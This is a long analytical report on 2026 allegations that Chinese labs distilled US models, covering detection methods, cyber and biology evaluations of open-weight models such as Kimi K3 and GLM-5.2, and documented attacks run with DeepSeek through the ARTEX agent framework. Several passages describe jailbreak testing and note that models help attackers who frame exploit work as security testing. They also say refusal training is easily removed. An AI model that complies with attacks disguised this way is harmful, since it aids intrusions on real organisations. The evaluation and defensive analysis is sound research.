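Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It published its conclusions but not the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports US limits on chip exports to China. It argues in its post that distillation explains a significant part of the Chinese companies' progress and strengthens the case for those limits.

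The US government made similar accusations in April 2026. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development and cites the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. But large-scale collection does not show that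 the companies needed distillation to build similar models.

Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, so the agencies may have meant a later version or given the wrong end date. The inconsistency makes it harder to work out which teacher model could have influenced which student model, though it does not disprove the allegation.

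The agencies have access to intelligence that outsiders lack, but they also serve a government competing with China over AI. The advisory came weeks before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

### Replies and independent doubts

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. None of the six companies in the September advisory immediately responded to Bloomberg either. China's embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, summarises the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation about Kimi K3. The Ministry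 of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled from US models, but said that distillation was widespread in both countries.

US companies also use distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI models on OpenAI's outputs. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model. Sequoia says this was legal because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models.

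OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His caution is more notable because he had a commercial reason to support the accusation that they had.

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model, but that the amounts attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax were large enough to matter. This estimate depends heavily on the length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would contain only about 16 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on. The companies may also have used some of the exchanges to sort or check data without training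 on the answers.

The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 five weeks later. A company can start collecting data from a new model quickly. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. So Moonshot could have added some Fable data late in training, but Fable is unlikely to account for most of Kimi K3's ability. Older Claude models could have contributed more.

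### Detecting distillation

Companies look for distillation in their usage records. Warning signs include heavy, repetitive use focused on a few valuable skills, or many accounts that behave alike. Legitimate customers can also look suspicious, especially universities and testing bodies that send thousands of similar questions.

The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers could receive worse answers without knowing it. Altered answers could also distort government tests, because an evaluator that unknowingly received them would underestimate the closed model and how far its open-weight rivals lag behind it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the agencies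 want companies to tell safety researchers and independent evaluators about such changes.

Outsiders can look for traces of the teacher in the student's text. A student that calls itself Claude may have been distilled from Claude, but it could also have learned this from Claude conversations on public websites. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that general similarity between two models' text was not enough to identify the teacher. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech identified it from five candidates much more often than chance, though far from perfectly. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that this method always chooses one candidate, even if none of them taught the student.

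Testing for distillation is easier when an earlier version of the student is available. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the two versions to see whether the later one has moved towards a particular teacher. It accepts a match only if two separate sets of prompts give the same result. The method suits open-weight models because their developers often publish a series of versions. However, the candidate teachers may have learned from one another, so a student of one can resemble several.

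A company can make its model easier to trace by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) had two watermarked teacher models write 40,000 passages each and trained student models on them. A test detected the watermark in 79% and 81% of the students' texts, but in only 1.3–1.4% of texts from similar students trained on unwatermarked teachers. At these rates, a few dozen texts would be enough to tell the two groups of students apart. However, a developer could weaken the pattern with further training, and a watermark cannot help with text that a company released before adding it.

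These methods can show that a student learned from a teacher. They cannot show how much it gained.

### What transfers in experiments

Distillation can greatly improve small models. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes how DeepSeek showed this by fine-tuning small models on answers from its own reasoning model.

A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that small models can struggle to learn from the reasoning of much stronger ones, even when that reasoning is correct. The paper gives a student part of a correct solution and measures how often it can finish the problem. If the student usually fails, the solution may be too advanced for it to learn from. Lambert says developers of open reasoning models have had the same trouble, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model. The agencies' lists of powerful US models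 may therefore be a poor guide to which models helped most.

*Reasoning Scaffolding* argues that common distillation methods pass on knowledge and fluent style but often neglect deeper reasoning. The paper proposes an alternative, which is an incentive to emphasise the weaknesses of existing methods. Students can also pick up unwanted habits. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an experiment in which a teacher tended to use one unsafe computer command first. Its students did so in 30–55% of cases, compared with 0–10% for the baseline, even though the researchers had filtered the training data. This is a secondary account of one experiment, but it suggests that removing obvious examples of a behaviour may not stop a student from learning it.

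Kimi K3 and other leading models are much larger than the student models in many of these experiments and go through far more reinforcement learning. So although the results show what distillation can do, we cannot infer from them how much it contributed to a particular leading model.

### What "how much" means

The teacher's contribution is the difference between the student's ability and what it would have had without the teacher. That difference depends on the rest of its training, as these invented test scores show:

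| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without teacher data | 20 | 50 |
| With teacher data | 45 | 60 |

The teacher adds 25 points before reinforcement learning but only 10 points to the finished model, because reinforcement learning can build some of the same skills. No single share of the final score can therefore be attributed to the teacher.

This may explain part of the disagreement. The agencies could be right that Chinese companies used distillation heavily, and Beren could be right that they would lose little without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off from distillation would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent companies that lack the data of larger technology firms. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios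 has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as US companies get better at preventing it.

Their predictions differ mainly on how easily a company could replace the teacher model. Beren thinks Chinese companies could hire domestic experts to write examples, as US companies do, but choose distillation because it is much cheaper. A government would therefore learn more by measuring how much extra time or money a developer would need without the teacher.

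### Matched training

A public body could measure this directly by training several copies of the same model. One group would learn from a teacher model's answers. Another would answer the same questions itself and learn only from its correct answers. A third could learn from human experts' answers. All the copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning, and the body would test them on private questions. It could also keep training the copies that had no teacher until they caught up, and record how much extra computing that took.

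*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) used a similar design to compare original and rewritten versions of a teacher's reasoning. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on datasets of up to about 114,000 examples, then tested them on mathematics, coding and science. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges outnumber the examples in the largest dataset, so they could matter for a narrow skill or a small model, even if Interconnects is right that they had little effect on DeepSeek's largest model.

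The tests must be large enough to detect small effects. If two equally good students each have a 50% chance on every question, their scores on a 30-question test will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance. On a 500-question test, they will typically differ by about three. The body should also repeat the training several times, because random differences between runs can affect the result.

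The base model must not have already learned from the teacher. This is hard to ensure because recent public text contains many AI-written answers, so the body might need an older model or older text. It could also vary the model's size and the amount of reinforcement learning. If teacher data helped less and less as both grew, that would support Lambert's view that distillation is becoming less important. A public body cannot afford to repeat a leading model's full training, so it would still have to extrapolate to estimate the benefit for such a model.

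### Tests for traces

A testing body could also hold a company's watermark key privately and test new open-weight models for the pattern. It could then check an allegation without making the company reveal the key to competitors or asking the public to trust the company's own analysis. The body would need to test earlier versions of the accused model and comparison models that had never learned from the teacher.

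The standards body could then train comparison students on data containing, say, 1%, 10% and 50% watermarked text. If the accused model's detection rate matched that of the 10% students, the body would have a rough estimate of how much teacher text went into the model's training. Combined with matched training, this estimate could indicate how much ability the text added. The estimate would be too low if the developer had rewritten the text or if later training had weakened the watermark.

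### Exposed and withheld skills

Safeguards on closed models block access to some skills but not others. If a student model depends heavily on a closed teacher, it should lag further behind the teacher on the blocked skills than on the others. A public body can test this because it can examine closed models with their safeguards off.

Suppose a student trails by three months on exposed skills and eight months on withheld ones, a difference of five months. A similar developer that does not use the teacher trails by four and six months, a difference of two. The remaining three months might be due to distillation. The comparison developer is needed because some skills are harder to learn than others, with or without a teacher.

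This design has two main weaknesses. Developers choose which skills to work on, so a student might be weak at hacking because its developer did not train it for that. Withholding a skill may also not fully prevent the student from learning it. The student that recognised 3s, for example, had never seen one. Text carries less information than probabilities, but outputs that safeguards permit can still transfer some harmful capability.

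### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's cyber results?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking because Moonshot distilled it mostly from Claude. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so training on Claude's answers would have improved Kimi K3's general skills and coding but added little hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with such safeguards off, which revealed abilities that Moonshot could not have copied through the ordinary service.

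The explanation is plausible. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals do not explain its low scores. But the scores would also have been low if Moonshot had learned nothing from Claude and had done less work on hacking. The test also compared Kimi K3 with the US models that were best at hacking, so its weakness looks larger than it would against typical leading models.

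GLM-5.2 is evidence against the explanation that blocked answers leave distilled models especially weak at hacking. The agencies accuse its developer, Z.ai, of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on cyber tests and six months overall. If blocked answers usually had that effect, the cyber lag should have been the longer one. Z.ai and Kimi K3's developer may have used their teacher models differently, so the explanation could still hold for Kimi K3.

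Kimi K3's general and cyber lags are harder to compare. The model was 95 days behind on Artificial Analysis's general index, but its overall cyber estimate came from a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to run its usual cyber tests on the model after Moonshot published the weights, and those tests could produce a cyber lag to compare with the general one.

A stronger test would compare closely related skills, such as repairing a software flaw, which Claude will often help with, and building an attack on it, which Claude's safeguards restrict. Distillation would be a much more convincing explanation if Kimi K3 did nearly as well as the best US models at repairs but much worse at attacks, and if models from developers that had not used Claude did not show the same gap. The present results are compatible with distillation, but they give little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that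 Moonshot put less effort into the model's hacking ability.

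## What a released model adds to a person's abilities

By mid-2026 the best open-weight models could carry out parts of a cyberattack without human help, and hackers were already using cheaper ones. There is much less evidence that these models give people new abilities. In the attacks that security companies have documented, AI mostly helped hackers use familiar techniques faster and against more targets. The one randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work found no significant benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a large one.

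### From a test score to harm

A released model with a high test score can cause harm only if it complies with harmful requests or its user can make it comply. Its help must also improve on what the user could already do, and someone must then use that help. Researchers study each step with different evidence.

| Step | Usual evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks and simulated attacks | Which tasks the model can complete | Real defences and equipment, and whether people need the help |
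| Safeguards | Refusal rates | What a casual user can get from the unaltered model | What someone who alters the weights can get |
| Human uplift | Trials with and without the model | How much better people do because of the model | Attackers with more skill, time or money than the volunteers |
| Real misuse | Incident reports and attackers' records | That attackers used the model, and for what | Undetected attacks, and what would have happened without the model |

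Most evidence on recent open-weight models concerns capability and safeguards, because evaluators can test both within days of a release. Trials take months, and incident reports come only after an attack.

### GLM-5.2's abilities and refusals

In July 2026 CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. It based this estimate partly on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that earlier benchmarks counted any crash as a success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Their benchmark awards up to 16 flags per task, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

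The 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it does not have to discover the flaw. Its position is similar to that of an attacker who studies a published fix and then targets people who have not installed it. GLM-5.2 collected 21.4% of the flags, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

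CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into complying. That jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it carry out 10 ExploitBench tasks itself, with up to 300 messages for each. The tasks have no stated criminal purpose, and a professional hired to test a browser would do the same work. Refusal rates for openly malicious questions are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will help an attacker who describes the job as security testing.

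DeepSeek's models did much worse under jailbreaks in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that they gave detailed help with harmful requests in 95–100% of CAISI's tests, while US models did so in 5–12%. GLM-5.2's result suggests that at least one Chinese developer has made its model harder to jailbreak, although CAISI may have used different requests each year.

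GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The test therefore cannot show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

### Kimi K3's abilities and what it added

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. They compared it with GLM-5.2 and with the US models that were best at hacking. The table combines NIST's figures with the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder.

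| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

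Kimi K3 scored 32% by collecting about a third of the flags, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The model might still manage this occasionally. If it succeeded on 7% of similar tasks, it would fail all 41 tasks about one time in 20.

"The Last Ones" is the simulated company network that UK AISI also used in its study of the lag. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to measure its reliability, since a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from less than 1% to about 45%.

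NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network used in the test had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the completed run does not show how reliably the model could attack real companies.

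Comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 is a basic test of marginal risk, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored about eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench and got six steps further through the network. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one test suite. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solutions.

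Open-weight models may already match closed ones on easier work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 test by the Israeli company A Security, in which AI agents attacked web applications containing planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, while GLM-5.3 and the best of five closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the seven-point gap is about one flaw per application.

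DeepSeek's cost advantage was much larger, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, although these figures cover only part of the system. A Security built the test around its own product and did not include any Anthropic models. Finding planted flaws in web applications is different from building an attack on a modern browser, so the result does not contradict Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench.

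### Two scores for the same model

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later. Neither report explains the difference, which is about 20 flags out of 656 if each of the 41 tasks offers all 16 flags.

Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. CAISI gives a margin of 0.9 points, which appears to be a standard error. If the joint result has the same margin, chance would produce a difference of three points or more about one time in 50.

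The set-up is a more likely cause. CAISI wrote its own version of the benchmark and ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, the same kind that Z.ai appears to serve to its users. A different host or software version could change the score.

ExploitBench also has two variants, described in Anthropic's account of testing Claude models. In the "nudged" variant, the software prompts the model to continue if it stops early and to finish when it nears its limit of 300 turns. CAISI already used nudging, which should usually help, so switching it off would probably not raise the score. The number of attempts could matter more. Anthropic ran three trials of each variant and reported both the best level reached and the average number of flags. GLM-5.2's score would have been higher than an average of single attempts if the joint assessment had counted a flag won in any of several attempts.

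The published reports do not show which of these explanations is right. Until they do, comparing models within one report is safer. Comparing Kimi K3's joint score with GLM-5.2's earlier one would make the improvement almost 11 points instead of eight.

### Judging a model without its safeguards

A developer's filters, monitoring and bans don't apply to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, so the model's refusal training is the only remaining barrier. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse, and that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models.

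Evaluators should therefore measure what a self-hosted model can do without its safeguards. CAISI says its refusal results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, but a determined user could get more from it.

CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place for its capability tests too. This probably did not lower the ExploitBench score, because the model never refused those tasks. It could matter more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some questions and its answers may understate its capability.

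Evaluators should switch off closed models' filters when measuring how far GLM-5.2 trails those models, but leave them on when judging what GLM-5.2's release adds for a criminal, who could otherwise use the filtered public versions. A closed model might be twice as good at building attacks and still be less useful to an attacker if its filters stop the work after a few messages.

Refusal rates still help predict casual misuse, because refusals hinder people who use a hosted copy of the model and cannot alter it.

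### Worst-case testing by developers

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to make a dangerous version of it to estimate what a determined user might achieve. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training copies of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

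Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both subjects. The trained version might have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 tested the model's total danger, and the comparison with other open-weight models tested its marginal risk. A release could pass either test and fail the other. A model might be only slightly better than open-weight rivals that are already dangerous, or much better than its rivals and still harmless.

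OpenAI chose the tests and the threshold itself, and it had an interest in releasing the model. Attackers can also work on published weights for years, using methods and data that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. The estimate from a worst-case test can therefore become too low over time.

The government tests of 2026 were less demanding. CAISI did not test any models with their refusal training removed, and UK AISI did not specially tune the open-weight models in its July study. Their results are better evidence of what people can get from a model as released than of how dangerous someone could make it.

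Public bodies could make worst-case tests easier to compare by reporting a model's abilities after fixed amounts of extra spending on expert time and computing, such as $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million. A great many people could afford to make a model dangerous if it took only $1,000, whereas at $10 million the main concern would be states and large criminal groups, which have other options as well.

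### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the finished models the omitted material.

The filtered models resisted further training on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times the resistance of models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

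The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most when the knowledge is hard to find or only an expert could piece it together. It does less to stop a user who already has the right documents and needs help understanding them.

Training data is harder to filter for hacking than for biology, because repairing a security flaw requires some understanding of how attackers exploit it, while writing good software requires no knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A developer who removes too much material about attacks could make the model worse at defence.

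Chinese developers are trying to make this separation anyway. Ding and Anderson reported in Business Standard in November 2026 that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. These decisions followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

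Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate the risk. Their article gives no scores from before and after the changes, so it is unclear how much ability the companies removed.

If Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were better than its Kimi K3 at ordinary programming and repairing flaws but no better on ExploitBench, this would suggest that Moonshot had held back K3.1 Pro's offensive ability. Evaluators could then give the model relevant documents, or train it further, to see how easily the ability returned.

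### The laboratory trial

The most direct evidence on biological uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with language models or with only the internet. Together, the tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

In the group with language models, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The groups were about the same size, so one more success in the model group would have made the rates nearly equal.

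The trial was too small to detect even a large effect on completing the whole sequence. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the success rate without the model and *p*<sub>2</sub> the rate with it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a model doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people per group to detect it, or 640 in all. With about 76 per group, the trial had less than a 30% chance of detecting a doubling. It could have reliably detected a quadrupling, which requires only about 50 people per group.

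The results for individual tasks are more favourable to the models, with the model group succeeding more often on four of the five. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

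The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Its participants were novices, and a trained biologist might ask better questions or need less help. The results are good evidence that the models of that time did not make difficult laboratory work easy for beginners, but not that current models would have no effect.

Measuring the marginal risk of a new open-weight model would be harder still. Researchers would need to compare people using the best existing open-weight model with people using the new one, and the difference would probably be small. If 10% of people succeeded with the existing model and 13% with the new one, a trial would need almost 1,800 people per group to detect the difference, and no government could run a trial that large for every release.

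It would be more practical to run occasional large trials and use them to check which cheaper tests predict human success. Researchers could also score how far each participant gets, which gives more information than counting the few who finish. NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift, open for comment since November 2026, is a chance to agree on such methods.

### Attacks that used DeepSeek

CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported in late October 2026 that a China-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda had used DeepSeek to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group's targets in at least 14 countries included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and US defence companies.

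The group ran DeepSeek inside ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several AI agents. A human operator stayed in control and gave instructions at important points. The group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

The number of successful attacks is uncertain. CrowdStrike's report confirmed activity inside the networks of nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised. That figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in.

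Some successes also depended on material the hackers already had. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 file of authentication keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. The operator also supplied a key to the organisation's private network, apparently from a 2024 leak. The agents used the keys quickly, but a human hacker would also have found them valuable.

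Other investigators have found DeepSeek's models used in similar attacks. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes a November FBI alert saying that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate attackers' use of ARTEX. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the attacker presents the work as security testing. CAISI had found the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

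In August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group used DeepSeek to write attack code and another used it to map a company's domains. But AI may not have caused the whole increase, since the groups might also have hired more people or received new orders.

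TeamT5 had not seen any attacks that used Kimi K3, which its researchers thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Moonshot had released the model only weeks earlier, so this may change. Still, the most capable open-weight model is not necessarily the one that attackers use most.

### What attackers could have done without it

Vapor Panda could have carried out many of these attacks by hand, but more slowly. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Agents also try many things that fail, so the higher rate does not mean 37 times as many break-ins. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the system probably let one operator use more techniques against more targets than manual work would allow.

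The attack techniques were familiar. Meyers said the main threat was greater speed and scale, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Microsoft, which tracks several groups that use ARTEX, also found no new techniques in the program.

Attackers could have achieved some of this speed without a language model. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes one group that tried passwords so fast that 2,900 sign-ins failed in one minute, which a simple script can do. A language model is more useful for choosing what to try next, as in another case where an agent went from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a cloud vault in five minutes.

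The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that such tools "trade stealth for speed", because they generate heavy traffic that defenders can notice. A spy who wants to stay hidden for years might do better working by hand, at least until someone builds a quieter tool.

Attackers could also have used closed models. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* says the program's documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV describes hackers who used ChatGPT and Claude Code in real attacks. Amazon found a campaign that stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for further attacks. But TeamT5's chief analyst said Western models' safeguards take much more effort to bypass. Without DeepSeek, attackers would probably have faced more refusals, higher costs and a greater risk of losing their accounts.

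They also had other open-weight models to choose from. The FBI lists GLM and Kimi among the models that work with ARTEX. Withholding one new model would therefore have made little difference unless it was much better or cheaper than those already available.

It is also unclear how much the attacks depended on open weights. Korea JoongAng Daily says Vapor Panda may have saved money by running models on its own machines, but this is not confirmed. If the group used DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek could have monitored its requests and blocked its accounts, so the attacks would be evidence of weak safeguards on a service. If the group ran its own copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have stopped the attacks.

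Investigators also disagree about whether AI gave the attackers skills they lacked. CrowdStrike describes Vapor Panda as an already sophisticated group that can now attack more targets. According to iTnews, a Google researcher called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. If so, the number of capable attackers could grow, which is a different problem from experienced groups working faster.

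A public body could test these possibilities on a simulated network with active defenders. It could give novices and experienced testers the same targets and have them use ordinary hacking tools, an older open-weight model, a new open-weight model, or a closed model with its safeguards on. It would record how many targets each person broke into, how long this took and how often the defenders noticed. A new model that helped experienced testers work faster but did not help novices break in would mainly increase the number of attacks by existing groups. If novices succeeded only with the new model, its release would also create new attackers.

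## How use of open-weight models is tracked and what users risk

Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, because a company that runs its own copy does not have to tell anyone. Download counts and traffic records suggest that use is large and that much of it involves Chinese models, but analysts cannot convert either measure into a number of users. The risks to users are also only partly measured. The best-documented risk is that outsiders can hijack software agents built on a weakly defended model.

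### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files on a site such as Hugging Face | Misses copies that people share privately or get elsewhere; automatic repeat downloads inflate it |
| Derivative models | Published models whose makers name another model as their base | Misses private versions and undeclared bases; near-identical uploads inflate it |
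| Routed tokens | Text that passes through a service such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many models | Misses self-hosted models and requests that go straight to a developer |
| Company surveys | Firms that say they use a model | Misses the amount of use, and models hidden inside products from suppliers |

Suppose Firm A's automatic testing system downloads a model 1,000 times in a month, once for each software test, and 50 engineers use the results. Firm B downloads the same model once, fine-tunes it privately and runs it on its own servers for a million customers, who each use 1,000 tokens a day.

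Firm A accounts for 99.9% of the downloads, although Firm B has 20,000 times as many users. Firm B's customers generate a billion tokens a day, but none of them pass through a routing service. Firm B's private version of the model does not appear among derivative models either. A survey would count each as one firm using the model, if the respondent knew about it.

Downloads are more useful for following a trend, as long as people's downloading habits stay the same. Even then, one large company could make a model look suddenly popular by changing its testing system.

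### What the routing data show

Uren (2026), in a commentary for the legal publication Lawfare, reports that 60% of US token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Two House committees, whose investigation he was writing about, warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because they leave out use on private servers.

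The 60% figure could also overstate the models' share of all AI use. OpenRouter suits developers who want to compare models and switch to cheaper ones, and its records don't include use of ChatGPT or of models bought directly from Anthropic. Adding the missing use of both open and closed models could raise or lower the share.

Token counts are also a poor guide to spending. Uren writes that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If the 60% of tokens that went to open-weight models cost $1 per million and the other 40% cost $30, open-weight models would account for about 5% of spending. Low prices encourage people to use more tokens, for example by letting an agent try a task several times.

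OpenRouter's worldwide figures group models by country. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 61.2 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens in the week to 13 September, or 48%, and US models for 21.8 trillion, or 17%. More than a third of the traffic is in neither group, possibly because the country totals include only the top-ranked models.

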